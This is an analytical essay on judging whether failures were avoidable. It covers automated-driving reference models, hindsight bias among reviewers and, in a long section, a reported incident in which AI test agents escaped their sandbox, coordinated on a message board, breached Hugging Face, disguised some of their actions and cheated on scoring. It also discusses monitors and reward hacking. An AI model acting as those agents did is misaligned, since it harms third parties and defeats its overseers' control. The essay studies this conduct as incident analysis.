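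Olleja and colleagues compared both of the annex's models with real drivers. They picked 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each one, another car cut in and the driver braked in time. They reconstructed these events, replaced the driver's braking with a constant speed, and let each model take over.

The competent and careful model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 cases in which it responded, and the median difference across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three cases, all of which involved the other car moving across quickly. The model waits the same 1.15 seconds however urgent the danger is, while people seem to respond faster when they have to. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked before the human in 28 of the 38 cases, and by more than two seconds in five of them. It once braked for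 a car that was still two lanes away.

These 38 drivers were all in near-crashes, so the sample excludes drivers who failed to avoid a crash and makes humans look better than they are. The bias is probably small, because only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their cases were crashes, and the volunteers were ordinary motorists not chosen for their skill. A model of a competent driver should do at least as well as they did.

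The two errors distort the verdict in opposite directions. In the example of the car cutting in at 54 km/h, a driver who reacts half a second sooner than the competent and careful model needs a gap of only 16 metres. If the gap was 18 metres, an automated car's crash would count as unpreventable under that model, even though such a driver would have avoided it. The fuzzy model may avoid a crash by braking at a slight drift that no sensible person would have reacted to, and the crash is then wrongly counted as preventable by a human. A regulator might still prefer the stricter fuzzy model in order to require safer cars, but that choice wouldn't make the model an accurate account of what a person would have done.

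Regulators have not settled on a better definition. Britain's Department for Transport commissioned research on its "careful and competent" benchmark partly because consultation had revealed no clear understanding of what it means. For the UN's newer rules on automated driving, a proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general comparator. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no single method would be preferred. This would avoid writing a flawed model into law, but it would let manufacturers choose the driver model that their own cars must outperform. Because the four models in the table differ so much, a verdict of "unpreventable" means little until the manufacturer names the model it used and shows the result under another one.

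### A model that starts from the automated car's speed

The robotaxi company Waymo has its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which reproduces the response time and evasive action of someone who is sober and already looking at the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that no real driver is so consistently attentive, which makes NIEON a demanding standard for reactions.

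They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Waymo system and then NIEON in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In the 16 conflicts that resulted:

| | Waymo system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to show that the Waymo system would prevent more than NIEON in a larger sample. The NIEON result shows that an attentive driver who reacted well would have prevented the collision in 10 of the 16 conflicts, all of which came from fatal crashes.

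The remaining six can't be called unavoidable on this evidence, because NIEON takes the automated car's behaviour before the conflict as given. If the automated car comes over a hill at 45 mph, so does NIEON, even if a careful person would have slowed to 35. The Tempe police made the same choice when they calculated stopping distances from the car's actual speed. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun, and they offer NIEON only for the second.

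Giving both drivers the same start isolates the effect of their reactions, just as changing a single instruction isolates its effect on an AI agent. But it can make a car that drives too fast look good, because the faster the car approaches, the less any human could do in the time left, and the better the car's quick reactions look by comparison.

### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo announced Reference Driver (ReD), a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also models what the person would do, including whether they would brake, swerve or both.

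The research behind it is Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects to make progress, stay in lane and not hit anything, so an oncoming car that crosses the centre line is a surprise, and swerving is a way to return to an expected state. The model repeats the following steps many times during a conflict:

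1. **Perceive.** The model doesn't receive the other car's exact distance and speed. It gets the angle that the car takes up in the driver's view and the rate at which that angle grows, known as looming. Below a certain rate, it notices nothing.
2. **Predict.** It generates many possible paths for the other car, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. Once the other car breaks a rule, it takes further violations more seriously.
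3. **Accumulate surprise.** It adds up how badly its current plan fits what seems likely to happen. Until the total reaches a threshold, it carries on as before, which produces a human-like delay.
4. **Choose a new plan.** It compares a limited number of manoeuvres and picks the one with the best expected result. It needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

Looming explains why the model, like a person, reacts slowly to distant dangers. For an object of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, the visual angle grows at a rate of about wv/d², so doubling the distance cuts the rate to a quarter. A car 1.8 metres wide that is closing at 10 metres per second looms at 0.0072 radians per second from 50 metres away but only 0.0018 from 100 metres. The model's reaction time therefore depends on the situation, which corrects the main fault that Olleja and colleagues found in the competent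 and careful model.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand until it matched human behaviour in two situations. In the first, the car ahead brakes, and they compared the model with published response times and braking data. In the second, an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane, and they compared it with people in a British driving simulator. They then tested the model, with the same settings, in a third situation, where a car turns out of a side road without giving way, and they report that it closely matched the drivers in a Canadian simulator study. The third test is the most persuasive because a model with enough settings can usually fit the data used to adjust it.

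All three situations involve two cars and no pedestrians, so none covers a child who runs out from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers wrote the relevant traffic rules into each situation separately, and the other car never reacts to what the driver does.

Waymo says that ReD can also show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict, which would fill the gap that NIEON leaves. This is plausible because Schumann and colleagues built on an earlier model of how drivers deal with uncertainty about what they can't see. But their three tests all begin with a sudden conflict, so they provide little evidence that the model would produce the right speed before one. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check this.

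### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it struck a nine-year-old girl on her way to school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is the main official account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the elementary school and turned north onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth on the side away from the Waymo car, ran between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it, and crossed the Waymo car's path. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

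Waymo responded in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo does not name the model. It was probably NIEON, which Waymo was already using, because ReD was not announced until months later. Waymo has not confirmed this, and its statement includes no reaction time, calculation or margin of error. If the model was NIEON, the simulated human approached at 17 mph because the Waymo car did. The phrase "in this same situation" suggests that the simulation started from the same conditions as the Waymo car, whichever model was used.

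The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, has asked about the car's approach. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency opened its evaluation five days after the crash to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". It noted that the school was nearby at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. It is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. In early September 2026 the NTSB still described its account as preliminary and had not determined a probable cause.

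### What a slower approach would have changed

The speeds that Waymo published are enough for a rough version of the missing comparison. A car that brakes steadily loses the same amount of speed *squared* over each foot of road. Between 17 mph and 6 mph, the car lost

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

A car approaching at less than about 15.9 mph (the square root of 253) would have stopped within the same distance, before reaching the girl.

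The limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal. But the NTSB places the crash only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. On these figures, a car that had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet would not have hit her.

The calculation assumes that the car would have braked at the same constant rate from either speed, starting at the same distance from the girl. If it braked at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, it covered about 10.6 feet between 17 and 6 mph, and from 15 mph it would have stopped with little more than a foot to spare. Two simplifications probably make 15.9 mph too low. Waymo says the impact was at "under" 6 mph, and an impact at 5 mph would raise the figure to 16.2. A slower car also covers less ground before its brakes engage, and a delay of 0.2 seconds would raise the figure to about 16.1 mph.

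Changing the car's speed also changes when it reaches the girl's path. She was running from the car's left to its right and was hit near the right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. A car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping. A much faster car might also have missed her by passing before she ran out, but that would not make it carefully driven. Fixing the distance at which she appears keeps this kind of luck out of the comparison.

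The same method can be applied to Waymo's imaginary human. If that driver braked as hard as the car did, then hitting her at 14 mph means starting to brake roughly a quarter of a second later (at 0.8 g). Over that quarter of a second a faster car loses more of its braking distance. For an approach speed of v, the impact speed squared is v² − 253 for the Waymo car and about v² − 253 + 9.4v for the human, and a negative result means that the car stops. These formulas give the same speeds however hard the two brake, provided that they brake equally hard:

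| Approach speed | Impact with the Waymo car's reaction | Impact with the human reaction Waymo's figure implies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | None | 2 mph |
| 15 mph | None | 11 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |

The third row shows Waymo's claim, which is consistent with the arithmetic. At every speed in the table, the car reacts better than the human. But a human who approached at 12 mph would have hit the girl more gently than the Waymo car did, and one who approached at just under 12 mph would have stopped before reaching her. So the claim that the car did better than an attentive human is true only if the human was also driving at 17 mph or not much slower.

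Phil Koopman, a researcher on the safety of self-driving cars, thinks the right question is whether a competent driver would have been going more slowly. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* reports his argument that a careful driver who sees a chaotic school drop-off slows down before any child runs out, expecting that one might. However, an academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* points out that Waymo cars follow the speed limit while many people in school zones do not, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. The bottom row of the table supports his point, since even an attentive human driving at the legal limit would hardly have begun to brake.

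Both may be right, since one describes careful drivers and the other describes typical ones. The regulation and Waymo's description of ReD both use a careful and competent driver as the standard, so the fact that many people speed past schools is a weak defence. It would be a good reason to think that replacing those people with Waymo cars makes the street safer, but that is a different claim from this collision being unavoidable.

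Nobody has published evidence of how fast careful drivers pass that school at half past eight. Investigators could measure speeds on 24th Street on ordinary school mornings, and separately observe trained drivers who don't know the test's purpose. If most of the careful drivers stay below 15 mph, the collision was probably avoidable by a standard that Waymo accepts. If they typically do 17 mph or more, Waymo's comparison is fair. Waymo could also run ReD along the street from the previous corner, with the model setting its own speed. Someone would first have to show that the model behaves like a careful person around children and queuing cars.

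## How reviewers judge avoidability after the event

Most failures have no equivalent of a reference driver. Nobody has agreed on a computer model of a competent triage nurse or security engineer, so hospitals, courts and companies ask experts to read the file and say whether someone should have prevented the harm. The experts nearly always know the outcome, which changes their answers, and two experts who read the same file frequently disagree.

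### Judging with the outcome known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He asked people how probable each of four outcomes had been. He didn't tell one group the result, and he told each of the others that a different one of the four had happened. On average, the uninformed group gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The uninformed group gave a Gurkha victory 21%, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38%.

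In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the result. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability, so they could not simply set aside what they knew.

Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they thought had happened. Staff interviewed after an incident may misremember in the same way, so a message written at the time is better evidence of what they expected.

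Later research has supported the effect. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's experiment in 2021 and found the bias again.

Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney showed in 1991 that outcomes also affect professional judgements of care. They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient, and wrote a second version of each with identical care but a permanent injury instead of a temporary one, or the reverse. They asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care, showing each only one version of a case. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the reviewers were significantly harsher when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary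 injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

Those doctors were judging whether the care met a standard. That depends on what the anaesthetist knew and did before the injury, so its severity should have made no difference.

Legal judgements show the same pattern. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, one group decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three quarters of them thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Another group saw parallel evidence but were told that a flood had happened, and most of them called the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A warning about hindsight did not significantly change their verdicts.

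Hindsight also affects what experts notice. When radiologists in a lung cancer screening programme at the Mayo Clinic re-examined earlier X-rays, they could see 45 of 50 tumours in the outer lung that nobody had reported at the time. By then they knew which patients had cancer and where to look. Someone who searches an AI agent's logs for early signs of a known breach has the same advantage.

### How far reviewers agree

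Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published the best-known study of agreement between reviewers in 2001. Fourteen trained doctors made 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. They rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable by the best care, and 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable.

Agreement was poor. The reliability for two reviewers was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means that the ratings are all noise and 1 means that they separate the deaths perfectly. If one reviewer called a death probably or definitely preventable, there was a 16% chance that the next would agree and an 18% chance that the next would call it definitely not preventable.

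The reviewers' estimates in Hayward and Hofer's study also implied that 6.0% of the patients would have left hospital alive if they had received the best care. The figure fell to 0.5%, or about one patient in every 10,000 admissions, when Hayward and Hofer counted only patients who would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health and adjusted for how the ratings varied.

The figure fell partly because the question was stricter. Many of the patients were already close to death, so a doctor could prevent a death on a given day without extending the patient's life by much. The two figures count different harmful outcomes, so neither is the "true" number of avoidable deaths.

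The rest comes from the adjustment, which matters because a few strong opinions can inflate an average. Suppose 20 doctors review the same 100 deaths, and for each death exactly one of them says the patient would have lived. The average doctor then calls 5% of the deaths preventable, although in every case 19 of the 20 doctors reject the claim that the patient would have lived. A hospital that assigned one reviewer to each death would report about five preventable deaths and name different patients each time it repeated the review.

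Later studies have found similar or lower rates. Helen Hogan and colleagues reported in 2012 that reviewers of 1,000 deaths in English hospitals judged 5.2% more likely than not to have been preventable. Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues combined eight studies in 2020 and got a rate of 3.1%. These results support the claim that better care would not prevent most hospital deaths, but they don't make a reviewer's verdict on any one death more reliable.

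There is much less evidence about people who review AI failures. The closest is the re-examination of agents' failure logs described earlier, which found about half of the marked steps uncertain but did not test whether knowing the outcome had affected the reviewers. There is little reason to expect reviewers of AI failures to agree more than doctors do, since doctors can compare a case with standard treatments and decades of similar cases.

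### The objection to "if only they had"

Many safety engineers would leave counterfactuals out of incident reviews. Sidney Dekker, who trains accident investigators, argues that a list of things people failed to do describes events that never happened and doesn't explain what they did. *The problem with counterfactuals*, a blog post on software failures, gives two examples. A reviewer may say that an engineer should have written a test, but the engineer may have believed that existing tests already covered the feature. A reviewer may also say that a team should have paid attention to its email alerts, but the team may have learned to ignore an alert that required no action 90% of the time. A reviewer who stops at "they should have" doesn't discover these reasons, so the next team may ignore the alert too.

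The post recommends asking how people's actions made sense to them at the time. It also claims that counterfactual reasoning is useful only to someone with a time machine. That goes too far, because anyone who recommends a fix is making a claim about what would work, and the incident is an obvious case on which to check it. Suppose the company learns why its staff ignored the alert and decides to reduce false alerts. It is assuming that staff would act on an alert that was usually right. If they would have ignored it anyway because they were short of time, the change won't help.

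A defender of the objection could answer that prevention requires only a prediction about future incidents, not a judgment about whether the last one was avoidable. The two can differ. Blocking the exact route an attacker used would have stopped the last attack but may do nothing against the next, while better training may prevent many future errors even if it wouldn't have prevented this one. But people harmed by the last incident are still entitled to ask whether it was avoidable, and a prediction about future incidents doesn't settle that. Learning why an action made sense to the people involved shows whether an alternative was realistically open to them, but not whether that alternative would have prevented the harm. A review needs to establish both, and it should explain the decision first because reviewers who have already settled on a better alternative have less reason to ask why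 the action made sense.

### Precautions that help

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome does little, as Fischhoff's second experiment and the flood study show. Keeping it from them is more reliable. But reviewers also need it for part of the job. In the triage case, the post-mortem matters to whether faster treatment would have saved the woman but not to whether the nurse acted reasonably. The two judgements can be made in separate stages:

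1. Reviewers who don't know the outcome read only what was available at the time, and say what a competent person would have done.
2. Other reviewers, with the full record, estimate the chance that this action would have prevented the harm.

The files in the first stage should include similar cases that ended well. If every case ended in harm, reviewers will guess the outcome and the blinding will fail. Including harmless cases also shows how often reviewers would have intervened in cases where no harm followed.

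An organisation can also set the alternatives in advance. If a hospital decides in January that a score above 50 requires a doctor within ten minutes, a review in June can check whether staff followed the rule. Without such a rule, reviewers who already know what happened can pick the precaution that would have worked best out of hundreds of possible ones. If there was no rule, they can at least list the alternatives before they study how the harm unfolded.

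Reviewers can reduce their own hindsight bias somewhat by explaining how other outcomes could have happened. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists showed less of this bias about a diagnosis when they had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right. Having several reviewers give percentages independently before they talk also helps. Averaging these percentages removes much of the random disagreement but none of the bias the reviewers share, so a few reviewers who don't know the outcome are better than ten who do.

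### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can attack vulnerable software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities, but it meant the agents to work separately and without access to the open internet. The agents communicated through an improvised message board and found ways to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they obtained private code and credentials from Hugging Face.

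OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026. It describes several occasions on which staff saw signs of trouble:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance of the board |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to the test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
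| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known route; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the test, and linked the agents to the breach the next day |

Sources differ in how strongly they state OpenAI's conclusion about the early signs. The technical report says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says that they "should have". The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes a stronger claim, although the article quotes the technical report's wording.

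"Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, which is the weak sense of "avoidable" used in discussing the Tempe crash. "Should" adds that a competent team would have responded earlier. Neither word implies that an earlier response would have stopped the breach, which is what the headline claims.

The events of early July are the best evidence on that last point. Staff responded on 5 July, nearly a week before the breach. They rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and removed the credentials that the agents had shared. Yet agents got back on the internet by a different route just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming. The same repairs on 27 June would probably have failed too, because they would have left that other route open.

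Keeping the test switched off would almost certainly have prevented the breach, but anyone who proposes this has to say what would have allowed the test to restart. If OpenAI had paused it on 27 June, made the July repairs and then resumed, the breach might just have happened on another date. A better alternative is to stop the test until agents have no shared service that lets them reach each other or the internet. OpenAI removed the service from that research environment after 20 July, so it could do this once it saw the need, though some research tasks used the service to install software.

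Stopping the training and fixing the environment in May might also have produced a model less inclined to attack anything. The main model in the attack was still in training at the time, and its agents could use the message board and the unintended internet access. OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. Nobody has tested whether intervening in May would have had this effect, and a test would require training a comparable model under the corrected conditions.

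### Whether staff should have stopped the test in June

Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry into the breach in September, called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. He wrote this knowing about the breach, which the staff on call on 27 June did not know about, and the test was meant to get agents to attempt attacks.

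That doesn't excuse the decision, because responders had already established that agents were using a message board and had found a path through the network, which the test was not meant to allow. But OpenAI's account doesn't explain why continuing seemed acceptable. Staff may have thought the agents were safely contained, or they may have lacked the authority to stop an expensive experiment. These explanations would call for different remedies, so the safety engineers' question would be most useful here.

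Whether the harm was avoidable also depends on whose choices are being judged. The leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the message board or its significance, so they may have had no good reason to keep the tests off. But a team at the company had seen the board in late May, and responders had seen it on 27 June. OpenAI as a whole therefore had information that those leaders lacked, and it could have had a working procedure for passing that information on, even if the leaders themselves could not have put one in place.

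Warnings given before the breach would be better evidence of foreseeability than opinions formed afterwards. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents of this kind. To judge how seriously OpenAI should have taken such a warning, an investigator would need to know its exact wording and how many similar warnings had not been followed by an incident.

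Blind review could test the June decision. Investigators could remove the names and dates from the 27 June alert, mix it with 40 alerts from other tests, and ask 20 security engineers from other companies which tests they would stop. If 18 of them would have stopped this test but, on average, they would have stopped only four of the others, OpenAI's staff would have fallen well short of normal practice. If the same engineers would also have stopped 30 of the others, OpenAI could reply that nobody can run tests under that standard. The review would need engineers who don't recognise the case, and they become harder to find with every news story about it.

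### What OpenAI says its safeguards would have done

OpenAI makes stronger claims about safeguards that were not running during the test:

| Claim | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|
| Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach | Checks of its monitors against activity from the incident |
| The instructions and software around its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure | A new test that it created after the breach |
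| A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones | A trial on a set of records from the incident |
| Its product filters would have flagged the agents' hacking work as unsafe | Evaluations of the filters |

The monitoring claim concerns software that reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI already had such monitors in May but did not run them on these tests, so it could have used some form of monitoring. The claim, however, is about the system OpenAI was using in August. OpenAI acknowledges that in its retrospective analysis it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the breach. It doesn't say whether the system in the claim includes those improvements. If it does, the result may overstate what the monitors would have caught at the time.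 A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood on 7 July.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with this claim. A monitor that flagged every tenth agent would have caught the breach, but it would have sent thousands of alerts about a test with tens of thousands of agents. An alert also may not lead anyone to act. The alert on 27 June reached the right people, and they let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Whether the monitor would have prevented the breach may depend more on that rule than on the monitor's accuracy. The rule also sets a standard in advance for judging the next incident.

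The 100-fold reduction is in how readily a model misbehaves in a test. The breach came from a very large number of agents, so the product safeguards may have cut the chance of a breach by much less. Suppose that 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of starting an attack, and that one attack is enough. A breach is then practically certain. Cutting each agent's chance to 0.01% leaves a 63% chance that at least one of them attacks, if they act independently. On these invented figures, the probability that the safeguards would have prevented the breach could be as low as 37%. If the 100-fold reduction applied to the chance of the breach itself, the bounds used earlier would put that probability at 99% or more.

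The real agents did not act independently, because one agent's discovery could bring in hundreds of others. The safeguards might have done better than this calculation suggests if most agents had refused to join in, or worse if a few successes had been enough to draw in the rest. Only a rerun with many agents and a shared message board would show which would have happened. OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary and says that the reduction "can" be this large, but does not say which model it tested.

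The claim about the reviewing model has a similar gap. Flagging most of the dangerous actions in a record might not have stopped the attack, because the agents might have succeeded through an action that the reviewer missed. But blocking one early step might have stopped everything that depended on it. The records can't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

The claim that the product filters would have prevented the harm is probably true, but it is the least useful. OpenAI switched the filters off because they would have blocked the behaviour it wanted to measure. Leaving them on would have meant giving up the test, so OpenAI can offer the knowledge it gained as a justification. That justification doesn't apply to chain-of-thought monitoring, which could have run without changing what the agents were allowed to attempt.

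All four claims suit a company that wants customers to trust its products. The admission about missed signs is more credible than the claims in the table because it doesn't suit such a company, but it is also much vaguer.

### Which cause the remedy should address

OpenAI also found that task difficulty contributed. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. One possible alternative was to remove the unsolved tasks, which OpenAI had the data to identify before the breach.

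But this is only an association, and nobody has rerun the test without the unsolved tasks. Those tasks might be the ones that kept agents working longest, in which case a limit on working time would have helped as much. OpenAI would also have lost something by removing them all. A task that no model has solved may be impossible, but if a model does solve it, that may be the first sign of a new ability.

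To choose between such alternatives, reviewers need to know why the agents acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough, but a model deliberately escaping oversight would get round it.

OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. But in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had already got the answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, which it did not. Removing the solutions from Hugging Face might therefore have made little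 difference, while clearly telling the agents how the scoring worked might have removed the main reason for the attack. The evidence is the agents' own written reasoning, which is informative but can't show what they would have done if they had known how the scoring worked.

### What the outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. Their report provides strong evidence about what the agents did, because they studied about 1,300 transcripts and estimate that the agents in them were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

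The outside investigators' report provides almost no check on OpenAI's claims about what would have prevented the breach. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the signs that staff saw in late May. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job, though a reader who hears that outside experts investigated the breach could easily assume it was.

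One finding by Wijk and colleagues supports the common-sense view that stopping the test would have worked. Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The researchers think that something outside the agents ended their runs. The attack had already died down considerably by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, but the agents were also losing interest because they had found nothing useful about the scoring.

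The amount of material also limited the investigation. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to read the material and pick out passages for them to check. They report that the model made mistakes they did not catch for some time, that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that agents had disguised in the record. The disguises the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a better one would have been harder to find.

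OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted removal concerns how the main model was trained and used, which is relevant to whether different training would have prevented the breach.

METR had described a fuller kind of investigation on 28 July, the day before the parties agreed on the scope of this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access it asked for, and the investigation fell short on the items most relevant to avoidability:

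| What METR called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Origins in training out of scope |
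| For a deeper study, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Origins in training out of scope |

If investigators could run the models, they could repeat the test with one safeguard added at a time. Searching the training data could show how often agents had been rewarded for similar behaviour before the test, and when OpenAI could have noticed. Removing those episodes and retraining, at least on a smaller model, would test the claim about an earlier response in May. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a short one is still valuable for establishing the basic facts.

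Some companies may now give outside reviewers more access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish findings on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Similar terms at OpenAI would have addressed the restrictions on scope and publication, but they would not have let reviewers run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. OpenAI has kept copies of that model in restricted storage, so controlled reruns may still be possible if it agrees to them.

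## Proofs that a failure is unavoidable, and evidence from working alternatives

A series of similar failures, however long, can't show that such failures are unavoidable, though the people responsible often say they are. David Hume pointed out in 1748 that when one billiard ball hits another, we see the second ball move but never see that it had to. Watching a thousand collisions only makes us expect the movement. Immanuel Kant agreed, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, that experience can teach us that something is so, but not that it could not be otherwise.

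Suppose the company whose AI agent deleted a customer's records tries 200 different instructions, and the agent deletes the records every time. This is good evidence that instructions consistently fail to prevent the deletion. If the 200 are a fair sample of the instructions the company might write, probably at least 98% of such instructions fail. But the company has learned nothing about other kinds of alternatives, such as a database setting that refuses all deletions, which might work every time.

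Showing that nothing would have worked requires an argument whose premises also cover the untried alternatives. For example, according to police figures, the Tempe car needed 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, so no driver, however alert, could have stopped it in 50 feet. This argument covers every driver braking from that speed, which no number of test drives could do. It doesn't cover a driver who swerves or approaches more slowly, and it is only as reliable as the measurement of the car's braking. Mathematical proofs about AI systems have the same strengths and limits.

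### Facts that appear only once

A language model "hallucinates" when it makes a plausible but false statement. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that some models must do this at a minimum rate even if they learn from text without a single error. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody had for lunch. Roughly, it goes as follows:

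1. Suppose that 20% of the facts in the training text appear there exactly once. By a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the facts in any further text from the same source will be new.
2. A calibrated model, in their sense, makes statements about as often as they occur in the kind of text it learned from. About 20% of its statements must therefore be ones that it has never read.
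3. The model can't tell which unread statements are true, and most are false. Each birthday, for instance, has 364 wrong dates. So nearly all of that 20% will be false.

This gives a lower bound:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − two small terms

Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from step 2. The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as the ratio of false statements to true ones rises. If we ignore these terms, a model that is miscalibrated by 5 percentage points must still hallucinate at a rate of at least 15%. At 20 points the bound is zero, so the proof no longer rules out a model that never hallucinates.

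Kalai and Vempala also assume that each document contains at most one fact, that nobody prompts the model, and that no statement missing from the training text is far more likely than the other missing ones. *Innovation* (2026) explains that their framework counts as a fact anything that the source of the training text might contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it stated something true that Wikipedia lacks.

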